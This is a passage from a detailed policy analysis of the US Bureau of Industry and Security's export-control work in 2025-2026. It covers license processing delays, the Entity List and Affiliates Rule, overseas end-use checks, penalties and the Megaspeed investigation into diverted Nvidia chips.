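The average processing time for finished cases also leaves out how long unfinished ones have waited. Suppose an office receives 100 applications in a year, decides 80 of them in 30 days each and leaves the other 20 undecided. Its average for the year is 30 days. If it decides those 20 a year after they arrived, along with 80 new ones that take 30 days each, its average rises to 97 days, even though it has cleared its backlog. BIS's average could therefore have stayed near 60 days in 2025 because the agency was leaving its hardest cases undecided.

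BIS points out that 62 days is well under the 90-day limit, but the limit applies to each application, and BIS does not say how many exceeded it. The British government publishes a more useful measure, the share of applications completed within a set time. The *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024* shows that it completed 60 percent of 15,464 standard applications within 20 working days in 2024, short of its 70 percent target. An office can't improve that figure by leaving difficult applications undecided, at least if it eventually has to count them.

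### What exporters report

CSIS surveyed exporters between January and March 2026 through SIA and two other trade associations, and got 31 substantive responses. Of the companies that answered the question, 56 percent said their applications took more than 180 days on average, and a third reported averages of at least 300 days. Only 22 percent reported an average within the legal limit. The median was 210 days for companies that listed China as a main market and 135 days for the others.

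The survey has serious limits, most of which CSIS acknowledges. Companies with bad experiences were more likely to respond. About two-thirds of the respondents were in the semiconductor industry, 94 percent had more than 500 employees, and nobody could verify their answers. The two medians are based on answers from only 20 and 7 companies. They also can't be used to compare China with other destinations, because each company gave a single average for all its destinations. Kate Koren, who co-wrote the survey report, left BIS in January 2026, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), so she knows the bureau well but is not a detached observer.

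With so few companies, one response can change the results. If the 27 companies behind the medians were also the ones that reported review times, 56 percent is 15 companies. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' April 2026 press release, *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*, gives 58 percent for waits over 180 days and 31 percent for waits over 300. Those would be 15 and 8 companies out of 26, so one more response could account for the difference.

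The survey is consistent with BIS's 62-day average. It counts companies, so a company with three applications has the same weight as one with 300. If a tenth of all applications took 240 days and the rest took 42, the overall average would be about 62. A chipmaker whose applications were all in the slow tenth would report its experience to CSIS accurately, but that experience would be unusual for the bureau as a whole.

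The US-China Business Council's survey of July 2026, which also had 31 respondents, covered pending applications, which the official average leaves out. Two-thirds of the companies reported applications pending for at least three months, and 31 percent reported applications pending for one to two years. Most said that comparable licenses had taken one to three months before this administration. The council lobbies for easier trade with China, and its figures count companies with at least one old application rather than the applications themselves. An application that had been pending for two years in July 2026 was filed before the change of administration, so some of these delays may have begun under President Biden.

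### The pause of 2025

In early February 2025, BIS told its licensing officers to "hold without action" every application filed after February 5, according to Buchanan's *Department of Commerce Pauses Processing of All New Export License Applications* (2025), a law firm's alert that cites the officers. James Rockas, the acting head of the bureau, had asked to review licenses for consistency with the new administration's policy. Rockas came from a conservative advocacy group and had little experience with export controls, according to people familiar with the matter.

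BIS made no public announcement, and accounts of the pause differed. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025), SIA told its members that its sources said there was no formal hold and that officers had set aside some applications because of the delays. A trade lawyer said the head of the bureau's munitions division had confirmed a freeze to one of the lawyer's clients. The bureau's tracking website at least partly supports the lawyer's account. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) found February applications there that BIS had marked "Hold Without Action" and later sent to the other departments for review. BIS approved a license on February 25, around the time Rockas lost the acting post.

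The restart did not last. Bloomberg examined photographs of a licensing officer's written procedures, which showed that a pause was in effect in March. By June, BIS had lifted and reimposed the pause several times, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025). That month Tim Mooney, the acting head of the bureau's regulatory policy division, told an industry committee that licenses were moving but some were taking "a little bit longer". One member replied that they had not seen a license since January. Katherine Moy, a trade lawyer at Microsoft, said the process had "basically ground to a halt".

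Those are among the few on-the-record statements. Mooney, as an official, had no obvious reason to exaggerate the delay he admitted. His account and the committee members' can both be true, because BIS was approving some applications while holding others. Reuters' sources said in August that approvals continued, especially for allied countries, while Sean Stein, head of the US-China Business Council, said whole sectors had seen no movement.

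### Review by Kessler and Lutnick

Jeffrey Kessler took over the bureau in March 2025. Several people told Bloomberg that he insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every license, whereas his predecessors had rarely intervened in individual applications. In August 2026, one current and two former employees told NPR that he personally screened every application for fear of a wrong decision, according to WXXI News. The current employee could see no pattern in what he was looking for. Several people also told Bloomberg that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final say and had delayed chip licenses.

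Kessler could not personally review every application in detail. BIS processed about 122 applications per working day in 2025, and at five minutes each they would take him more than ten hours a day. He may glance at most of them and hold a few, which would slow only the cases that interest him. Or he may let files accumulate until he can get to them, which would delay routine sales too. The public accounts don't show which is closer to the truth.

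The administration denies that this review causes delays. People familiar with Kessler's remarks at a staff meeting in February 2026 said he told staff that there was no pause and that the bureau's statistics showed no change in the number of licenses issued. They also reported audible groans. The person who defended the bureau to Bloomberg called the accounts of that meeting and of Lutnick's involvement false. The person agreed that political appointees had exercised more control over the bureau's work but said this had not caused a backlog. A White House spokesman described the bureau's approach as "nimble and hands-on". The annual report in effect calls processing "expeditious", and Kessler did not mention a backlog in his July 2026 testimony to Congress.

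If Kessler did say that issuance had not changed, the bureau's own report makes this hard to defend. The same claim about processing times would have been easier to defend, since they rose by only two days from 2024 to 2025.

### Which causes explain the delays

The government shutdown of October and November 2025 could explain the small rise in average processing time from 2024, but not the complaints made in February, June and August, before it began. The shutdown lasted 43 days, and an earlier one of 35 days also left a heavy licensing backlog, according to FreightWaves' *Patience tried by export license backlog*. But only applications that BIS finished after the 2025 shutdown could have been delayed by it, and by then BIS had 49 days left in the year, about 15 percent of the days on which the government was open. If BIS worked at an even pace and each of those applications took 43 days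 longer, the shutdown added six or seven days to the 2025 average.

Even together, the shutdown and the fall in applications don't account for the lower output. At its apparent 2024 pace, BIS could have processed about 35,900 applications in the 322 days the government was open, slightly more than the 34,600 it seems to have received. It processed about 5,400 fewer than it received. The delays may have caused part of the fall in applications, since several companies told CSIS that they had stopped pursuing some sales because licensing had become too unpredictable.

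Lost staff probably explain part of the shortfall. Companies told CSIS that applications waited a long time for a licensing officer and that BIS lacked people who understood semiconductors. BIS also showed signs of strain well before the departures. Companies that asked it to classify a product waited an average of 141 days in fiscal 2022 and 201 days in fiscal 2023, according to BIS. Classification requests involve no sale that a political appointee might want to block, so this slowdown looks more like a shortage of capacity.

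The best way to tell a lack of capacity from deliberate delay is to see where an application stops. If it is waiting for an officer, or for an engineer at the Defense Department, the government lacks people. If every department has finished its review and the application still sits at BIS, more reviewers would not help. Several companies told CSIS that BIS appeared to hold China applications at the final approval stage while waiting for guidance from its leaders. A former senior official made a similar allegation about the 2025 pause in a letter to senators. He wrote that staff were printing out applications on which the departments already agreed so that the acting head could decide them himself. He called this a violation of ECRA.

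A lack of staff also does not easily explain why the pause began on February 5 and applied only to applications filed after that date. According to several people cited by Bloomberg, Kessler tells companies to call him to have a license approved, and an application that a phone call can release was probably not waiting for technical analysis. BIS was also able to send letters to many companies in May 2025 suspending or revoking existing licenses for China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports, With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025).

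This evidence suggests that staff shortages slowed licensing overall, beginning before 2025, while decisions by political appointees caused many of the longest waits, especially for China. Most of the evidence about the appointees comes from anonymous officials and from companies with an interest in faster approvals. But these sources describe the same behavior, and the tracking website and the photographed procedures confirm at least the pause. CSIS concludes that the problems are "primarily administrative" and recommends more licensing officers. That fits the applications waiting for an officer but not those at the final stage, because faster reviews would only add to the number waiting for Kessler's office.

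The bureau's leaders may also have delayed decisions because they did not know what the policy was. Koren told NPR that the administration had swung between protecting technology and promoting sales since Trump met Xi Jinping in October 2025, leaving the leadership unsure of its direction. An official in that position can avoid blame by doing nothing, since approving a sale might anger the China hawks and refusing it might upset the truce with Beijing. This would not explain delays in the first half of 2025, but it fits the long waits companies reported in 2026.

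BIS could settle much of the argument by publishing how long applications for each destination spend at each stage. Warren asked for something simpler, a comparison of applications received and processed, by August 12, 2026. She also asked whether Kessler personally reviews applications and whether the committees that resolve disputes between departments still meet regularly.

### Who bears the cost

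A new administration is entitled to review licensing policy, and closer scrutiny of sales to China may be worth some delay. But a hold is worse for the exporter than a refusal, which comes with reasons and a right of appeal. A company whose application is on hold gets neither, and it can't tell its customer whether to wait. Even a late denial settles that question. Jim Anzalone, a trade consultant, told Reuters that he had filed some two dozen applications to export chipmaking equipment to China, waited months, and then received four denials in one day.

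In the CSIS survey, 54 percent of companies said they had lost business because of delays, 42 percent had paid to store unsold goods, and 35 percent had paid legal or consulting fees. Of those that disclosed a value, 76 percent had more than $10 million in exports waiting. Most of these sales are delayed rather than lost. One company reported $6.5 billion in waiting exports, about three-quarters of the value of all US exports under BIS licenses in fiscal 2023. CSIS treats this figure as an extreme outlier that may include the company's whole product line, although single orders for AI chips have since become very large.

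The US-China Business Council reports that 73 percent of companies lost sales to Chinese competitors and that 36 percent lost at least tens of millions of dollars. Its percentages on losses are all multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that as few as 11 companies answered these questions. If so, the 73 percent is eight companies, and Stein's claim that companies have lost billions depends on a few unverified answers, though it may be right.

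Large companies can carry stock for a few months and hire someone to find out what has happened to an application. Small exporters often can't, and the CSIS survey included few of them. The delays also affect foreign customers and American laboratories. Anzalone reported delays for sensors, radars and sonar bound for Latin America, and during the pause lawyers worried about military parts for NATO allies. In the council's survey, 35 percent of companies reported delays with deemed export licenses for foreign employees.

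The effect of a delay on security depends on whether the buyer has another supplier. In the council's survey, 82 percent of companies said that their pending applications covered items with comparable foreign alternatives. Sellers have an incentive to say so, and "comparable" can cover a large difference in quality. Where they are right, a long delay means that an American company loses the sale and China is denied little. Where the American product has no good substitute, the delay amounts to an unannounced refusal, which may be what the administration wants for some of these products.

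## The Entity List, inspections and smuggling investigations

Most exports need no license, so BIS does not review them in advance. The Entity List lets it require licenses for exports to particular buyers, usually with a presumption of denial.

### How a company gets on the list

The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body chaired by Commerce, decides which companies go on the Entity List. State, Defense, Energy and, "where appropriate", the Treasury also have seats. According to the Federal Register (2024), the committee adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry. The standard for listing is much lower than for a criminal conviction. GAO describes it as a reasonable belief that the party is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

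The voting rule lets any one department keep a company on the list. The departments have less power to add a company, because a listing takes effect only when Commerce publishes a rule. The 2024 notice described the committee as making "all" decisions about the list. By September 2025, the Federal Register described it as "generally" making them. The change may mean little, but the new wording allows for someone else to make some decisions.

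Because the Entity List works by name, a subsidiary with its own legal identity could historically keep buying after BIS listed its parent, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. Setting up a new company is quick and cheap, but listing one takes evidence, agreement among several departments and a published rule. The list therefore loses value unless BIS keeps adding to it.

### From 465 additions a year to none

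BIS added 185 parties to the Entity List in 2013 and 465 in 2023, according to GAO. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists 142 additions among its achievements for 2025. The batch published in the Federal Register on October 9, 2025 (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2025) was the last for more than 13 months.

Senator Warren complained about the gap in her letter of July 29, 2026, which the Senate Banking Committee published. She cited a Reuters report from June, based on unnamed sources, that the government had held off listing more than 100 firms that officials considered security risks, among them the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Her letter is inconsistent on who held them back. In one place BIS "refused" to add the companies, and in another the Trump administration "blocked" BIS from adding them. If the second version is right, the bureau had done its part of the work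 and the decision lay elsewhere. (The letter also asks why there were "only four additions" in 2026, although Warren had just written that there were none. The four were Federal Register notices.)

Staff losses may have slowed the preparation of new listings, but they don't easily explain a complete stop. In November 2025 BIS removed one Chinese company from the list, along with six aliases of another, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities*. Removals normally need a unanimous vote, so the departments could evidently still agree on changes. The halt began three weeks before the trade truce with Beijing and fits well with the CSIS account of a pause on anything that might be seen to affect China. BIS finally added seven companies in November 2026, ten days after the Treasury Secretary complained on television that one of them was missing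 from the list.

### The Affiliates Rule

In September 2025 BIS tried to fix the problem of unlisted subsidiaries with the Affiliates Rule. A foreign company now faces the same restrictions as its listed owners if they hold at least 50 percent of it. The rule covers owners on the Entity List, on a list of military end users, and on parts of the Treasury's sanctions list. The Treasury has long used a similar test for its sanctions.

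The 50 percent threshold applies to the combined stakes of listed owners. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a firm and another owns 20 percent, the rule covers the firm. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* adds that the firm then faces the strictest restrictions that apply to any of these owners, even if the owner subject to them has the smaller stake.

The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. Suppose a listed company owns 60 percent of firm B, and B owns 50 percent of firm C. The rule covers B because of its listed owner, and it covers C because B is covered, even though the listed company's indirect share of C is only 30 percent. If the listed company owned 49 percent of B instead, the rule would cover neither firm, even if the company controlled B through board seats, because the test is based on ownership. BIS treats a large minority stake as a warning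 sign that obliges the exporter to look more closely.

This would move much of the work from BIS to exporters, who would have to find out who owns each foreign customer. The government's combined screening list, which companies now search by name, would no longer be complete. An exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, would have to determine the size of the stake or apply for a license, which would return some of the work to BIS.

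In the announcement BIS published on September 29, 2025, Kessler presented the rule as the end of a long-standing loophole: "For too long, loopholes have enabled exports that undermine American national security." China had leverage through its restrictions on rare earth exports. Under the truce the two governments reached in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, China suspended those restrictions in exchange for the United States suspending the Affiliates Rule. The rule had been in effect for six weeks when the notice in the Federal Register (2025) stayed it from November 10, 2025, to November 9, 2026.

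On September 24, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would run for two more months. BIS then extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule through January 10, 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The rule returns after that date unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS extended the suspension without considering public comments on the rule or giving a substantive reason.

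Rare earths matter a great deal to American manufacturers, so the exchange may have been worthwhile. But under it, BIS neither restricted subsidiaries automatically nor added them by name for a year, so a listed Chinese company could set up a new subsidiary with little risk that it would be restricted. The rule also would not have covered companies that buy for a listed party but aren't owned by one.

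### Inspections abroad

BIS's end-use checks include pre-license checks, which can hold up an application, and post-shipment verifications, in which an officer visits the buyer after delivery to see whether the goods are there and how the buyer is using them. BIS then rates the check as favorable, unfavorable (there are signs of a violation) or unverified (the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company had disappeared or would not cooperate). Staff are supposed to put the company on an internal watch list after an unfavorable or unverified rating, and also to open an investigative lead after an unfavorable one.

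BIS carried out 1,033 end-use checks in 2013 and 1,509 in 2023, according to GAO. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 in 73 countries. Officers stationed at American embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of these, or some 1,620. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) put the number of these officers at 12 in June 2025, which is about 135 checks each, or more than one every two working days. Representative Kamlager-Dove, in *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*, put the number at 11 in February 2026. The fiscal 2027 budget request uses a baseline of 25, which probably includes posts that Congress has funded but BIS has not yet filled. BIS had roughly 150 investigators in the United States in 2025 and has since added more, but it has not published a new total.

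BIS checks a very small share of exports to China and Hong Kong. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) found that BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports to the two for post-shipment verification in fiscal 2024, or one in roughly 10,300. In fiscal 2022, it selected one in about 32,600.

BIS objects to this kind of comparison. An earlier audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), published in May, dealt with Russia and Belarus. In its reply, BIS argued that the "vast majority" of US exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others pose no security risk. The first argument is hard to reconcile with the EAR, which cover most ordinary commercial goods even when they need no license. The second is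 fair, because some exports, such as soybeans, do not need inspection.

Neither audit counts shipments of controlled goods, which would be a better basis for comparison, but license approvals give a rough upper bound. BIS approved 32,365 applications in fiscal 2023 and carried out 1,509 checks, about one for every 21 approvals. This ratio overstates how often BIS checks controlled shipments, because one license can cover many shipments over four years and some of the checks concern goods that needed no license. The true rate for controlled shipments must be well below one in 21, though probably far above one in 10,300.

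The May audit gives reason to doubt that BIS makes up for such thin coverage by picking the right shipments to check. Auditors examined checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023 that eight specialists had chosen. Most of the specialists gave no sign of using the bureau's targeting guidelines, and one did not know the guidelines at all. One searched the previous 12 months of shipments, while another went back five years. The specialists worked largely by hand through millions of shipping records, which a senior BIS official likened to "finding a needle in a haystack". The fiscal 2027 request would add 57 analysts to their office, according to Sheppard Mullin.

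BIS replied that nearly 20 percent of its 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus had come back unfavorable or unverified, which it took as proof that the checks work. Only the 38 unfavorable checks, fewer than 6 percent of the total, turned up signs of an actual violation, and the other 94 were unverified. A high failure rate also does not show that the specialists chose the right shipments to check, because random selection would have done as well if 20 percent of all comparable shipments would have failed. BIS would have to inspect some randomly chosen shipments to find out, and the auditors concluded that it had no real way to measure what the checks contribute to compliance.

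BIS's follow-up was also weak, which is harder to excuse because follow-up needs no travel. In 15 of the 94 unverified checks, BIS had failed to put the company on the watch list, and in another 19 it did so only after the auditors asked. One company went on the list 706 days after BIS closed the check. The June audit found similar lapses for China and Hong Kong. Of the 642 verifications BIS approved in fiscal 2020 to 2024, 99 were still open, and BIS had never carried out 23 of these. Another 38 had been open for more than a year. The case-management system can't alert anyone to an overdue check, so supervisors have to look up each one, and the bureau's managers learned of the 99 from the auditors.

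In his reply to the June audit, Kessler disputed the finding that BIS had not taken adequate action, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. He promised to fix "the last administration's weaknesses". Some of those weaknesses predate that administration. The period under review began in October 2019, during President Trump's first term, and a March 2020 audit had already found inconsistent targeting and checks that had stayed open for years. BIS responded to that earlier audit by promising written procedures, and the resulting guides explained how to enter data.

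BIS accepted both recommendations in the June audit and most of those in the May one. But it rejected a recommendation to estimate how many high-risk shipments it should check, saying an "arbitrary number" would encourage staff to rush. The inspector general pointed out that BIS already sets yearly targets. Without that estimate, Congress can't tell whether 65 officers abroad would be too few or too many.

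Even a thorough inspection can confirm only where AI chips are on that day, so some lawmakers want the chips to report their own location.

### Penalties

BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction or about $374,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay the maximum, about $252 million, for shipping about $126 million of equipment without a license to a Chinese company on the Entity List.

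The German engineering company Bosch received a much lighter penalty in June 2026. Between September 2020 and September 2024, it supplied Huawei with about $72.4 million of sensors and automotive software. The goods were foreign-made, but the foreign direct product rule covered them. Bosch reported itself and cooperated, and its penalty was $36.2 million, half the value of the goods and a quarter of the maximum. BIS suspended about $3.6 million of this to offset profits that Bosch is handing over under an agreement with the Justice Department.

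Whether fines of this size deter companies depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a company earns $30 million in profit on $100 million of illegal sales. With a fine of half the sales, or $50 million, breaking the law is profitable on average unless the chance of being fined exceeds 60 percent. With the maximum fine of $200 million, that threshold falls to 15 percent. These figures leave out prison, legal costs and damage to the company's reputation. A discount for companies that confess makes sense, since BIS would otherwise miss many violations. But David Peters, the head of Export Enforcement, considers even the maximum too low "to punish and deter bad actors", according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*.

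Penalties are also a slow measure of enforcement. According to the May audit, a case usually takes four to five years to investigate and close. BIS had closed only seven of the 290 cases involving Russia or Belarus that it opened in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Part of the jump in penalties from 2024 to 2025, which the bureau credits to the Trump administration's tougher approach, therefore comes from investigations that began earlier. A single settlement with Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design tools, also accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties in 2025.

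Indictments are a better guide to recent effort, and they rose from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025. But not all of these cases concern advanced technology. The bureau's list of convictions for fiscal 2025 includes people who trafficked guns to Mexico and one who exported stolen cars.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, bought large numbers of them for data centers in Southeast Asia. It denies any diversion, and the Commerce and Justice departments announced no charges against it in a joint statement on November 16, 2026. They issued the statement to defend Commerce against criticism that it had stalled the case.

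According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), which reviews the statement, Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the statement describes as the company's chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the same month.

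*Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg article carried by Hindustan Times, relies mainly on anonymous sources for its account of what happened next. In late summer 2025 Singapore's police questioned Alice Huang and barred her from leaving the country. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then called Kessler to ask whether BIS had been involved, which it had not. Bloomberg could not establish whether Teter asked Kessler to do anything about the investigation.

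In the following weeks, according to the same sources, BIS staff had to send any request to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first. They were also told not to mention Megaspeed or its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in outside communications. Teter meanwhile contacted BIS employees directly and asked one for a meeting. The employee declined. Teter replied that he did not understand why, since Kessler had given him permission to talk to the staff. The employees forwarded his email to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case according to the rules.

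Nvidia has not denied the call. Its spokesperson said that the company talks to officials to answer their questions and ask for guidance. BIS said that it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book", which does not address whether Kessler restricted contact with Nvidia.

The call is therefore fairly well established, while the reports of restrictions come from anonymous sources. Even if both happened, their order does not prove that one caused the other. Kessler also insisted on reviewing nearly every license, so he may simply have wanted control of a sensitive case. But the sources told Bloomberg that the approval requirement applied only to Nvidia, which a general habit of micromanagement would not explain. His written reply to the employees, though, is hard to read as an order to be lenient.

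The New York Times first reported on the investigation in October 2025, and Senator Cotton raised the case with Lutnick in a letter dated October 13 (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). In mid-November Nvidia said that it had visited Megaspeed's data centers and found everything where it should be. Bloomberg compared Nvidia's count with trade records and found that the count left out about 50,000 chips. Nvidia said in December that it had since found the missing hardware in other warehouses, but would not say how many chips were there. Two of the eight data-center operators that Nvidia claimed to have visited told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware.

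It is also unclear when Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed. The joint statement dates the "no sell" listing to June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newest processors in November 2025, worth about $787 million. Nvidia said that same month that it had asked the government whether to cut Megaspeed off and had been told no. Perhaps the chips came from earlier orders or from the hardware partners through which Nvidia sells. Large deliveries continued for months after the site visit.

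Bloomberg's sources said that the Justice Department asked BIS in late 2025 to pause its own work on the case, and that BIS made no progress after that despite having enough evidence to proceed. The joint statement confirms only that Justice took the lead in a criminal investigation. Such a request is a normal reason for a civil agency to pause its work, but a weaker reason to keep a company off the Entity List. Although a listing can alert a suspect, Megaspeed had known of the investigation since at least June 2025, and Commerce eventually listed it while the criminal investigation was still open.

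The dispute over listing became public in November 2026. On November 13 Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, State and War departments and the US Trade Representative had agreed for months that Megaspeed belonged on the list, according to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026). He blamed Commerce, as the department that writes the rule. The Trade Representative has no seat on the End-User Review Committee. If the Treasury took part, the three departments Bessent named would have had three of the five votes, enough to list the company over Commerce's objection. If it did not, State and War had two of four votes and needed the Energy Department's, but Energy's view is not public. Bessent did not say whether the committee ever voted. Warren had asked in July whether the committee still met regularly.

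Two days after Bessent's interview, Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk. Former Commerce officials made similar allegations in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. But the joint statement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, credited the investigation to the "excellent work" of Lutnick's department.

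Megaspeed told Bloomberg that Singapore's inquiry had ended earlier in 2026 with no action against the company. But Singapore's home affairs ministry says its investigation of Megaspeed and six other parties continues, according to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*. The police lacked evidence that Alice Huang had made false statements about server purchases, but they gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company. American officials also suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that investigators have not reached a conclusion.

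On November 23, 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List, 17 months after the site visit. In the Sophgo case, BIS had acted within three months. The six include Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba that had lent Speedmatrix money. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* reports that license applications for all seven companies face a presumption of denial.

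Chris McGuire, a former export control official in the Biden White House, argued that Megaspeed's listing would have almost no effect. Commerce had left out a designation called Footnote 4, which extends a listing to many foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already brings the most advanced chips under the EAR wherever they are made. On this reading, which seems right, the listing makes it much harder for Megaspeed to get a license for those chips, and the gap McGuire identified would apply to weaker foreign-made chips.

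House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case. On December 1, Jensen Huang spent 11 hours in a closed session with members of two House committees. According to the Hindustan Times, he told them that some of Nvidia's chips had been diverted to China, which the company had denied for years. The lawmakers also said he had acknowledged that Alice Huang once had unmonitored access to his devices in China, which bears on whether she could have obtained company information. He denied sharing secrets with her. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "willful blindness" and complained that he often said he could not recall.

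Teter briefed House members behind closed doors the next day, and the Senate Banking Committee scheduled Huang for a public hearing on December 3. Lutnick was due before the same committee on December 10. On December 1 Republican Senator John Kennedy said that Lutnick was no longer willing to appear and that he would vote for a subpoena, according to Business Standard's *US Commerce Secretary faces Senate subpoena threat over Nvidia chip exports*.

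### How many chips have been diverted

Huang's admission does not show how many chips reached China illegally. BIS gives no estimate in the main text of its annual report, and the figures in circulation measure other things.

The largest single figure comes from a March 2026 indictment, in which prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China. The defendants have not been convicted. The processors that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 cost about $45,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 56,000 of them, more than a quarter of the 200,000 AI chips that Kessler expected Huawei to make in 2025. The conversion is crude, because servers contain other expensive parts and older chips cost less.

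The joint statement gives a wider total of 17 defendants in six cases that involve "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. These charges leave out schemes that investigators have not found, and prosecutors may fail to prove some of the amounts they allege. The 50,000 chips in the Megaspeed case don't belong in a total of smuggled chips, because they are the gap between Nvidia's count and the trade records. That gap shows that Nvidia's account was incomplete, but not that the chips went to China. Chips that Chinese companies rented in foreign data centers don't belong in the total either, unless the exporter needed a license and did not have one.

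BIS could produce a better estimate with random inspections. Suppose exporters sent 500 similar consignments of advanced chips to one country in a year, and inspectors checked 50 of them at random. If the chips from five were missing, the best estimate would be that 10 percent of the consignments had been diverted, with a plausible range of about 3 to 22 percent. This estimate would be imprecise and would miss chips diverted after the inspections. But it would include diversion that nobody had suspected, and 50 checks is less than 3 percent of the number BIS carried out in fiscal 2025.

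## How companies press their case and what lobbying research can show

A company that wants a license approved or a rule changed can make its case through an advisory committee, a public comment, a negotiation over license terms, a lobbyist's visit to Congress or a call to a senior official. A few chief executives can also appeal to the President. Influence is hard to measure because the channels with the best public records probably matter least in disputed cases.

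### Committees and public comments

BIS has technical advisory committees in which specialists from industry and government discuss control thresholds and licensing procedures. Federal law requires such committees to announce their meetings and keep minutes, though they may close sessions on classified or proprietary matters. Members have a stake in the rules they discuss, but officials and competitors at the meetings can contradict them. CSIS recommends reviving the committees, along with formal channels for complaints about licensing.

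Public comments leave an even better record, since anyone can compare a company's letter with the final rule. But the main chip rules took effect before their comment periods closed, and BIS eased controls on the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in July 2026 without a comment period. Even when a company gets what it requested, its letter may not be the reason.

### Negotiating the terms of a license

BIS says agencies routinely discuss license conditions with individual companies and that Commerce, State, Defense and Energy all approve the final version, according to Freedom Bunker, a website that summarized a Semafor report. The practice makes sense, because the exporter may be the only party that knows whether a condition is workable. It also predates this administration. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said her department was working with Nvidia on which chips the company could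 sell to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Govt softens stance on Nvidia selling AI GPUs to China*. About a week earlier she had rebuked Nvidia for redesigning chips to fit export limits.

The public normally doesn't see these talks. In early 2026 Kessler gave Nvidia draft conditions for H200 sales to China, and Nvidia passed back edits from Chinese customers. The exchange became public only in December, through a House committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*.

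### Former officials

Few people understand the licensing system well, and many of them learned it at BIS. Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the under secretary's duties in President Trump's first term, is now a partner at the law firm Wiley Rein. She called Kessler "a patriot" in the Bloomberg article in Transport Topics. Kessler came to the bureau from private practice, where he had worked on national security issues involving China.

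Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government in a specific case they worked on, and it bars the most senior ones from lobbying their old department for at least a year. They may still advise clients behind the scenes. In the CSIS survey, 40 percent of companies had hired outside consultants or lawyers to help them get licenses. Several had hired law firms with personal ties to BIS officials just to find out the status of an application, which BIS used to tell applicants routinely. This shows that connections are worth paying for when the bureau stops answering questions, though not that former officials change decisions. Small exporters are less able to pay for this help.

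Nvidia's registered lobbyists include a former aide to Senator Amy Klobuchar and former lobbyists for Intel and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), according to Legis1, a website that tracks lobbying.

### Calls to Kessler and access to the President

According to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, Kessler tells companies that complain about delays to call him to have a license approved. The regulations give the under secretary a defined role only in appeals. If the sources are right, two identical applications could fare differently because one company felt able to call. They do not claim, however, that he approves licenses he would otherwise refuse. A call may only speed up an application that has already been reviewed, which would still help companies that wait six months or more.

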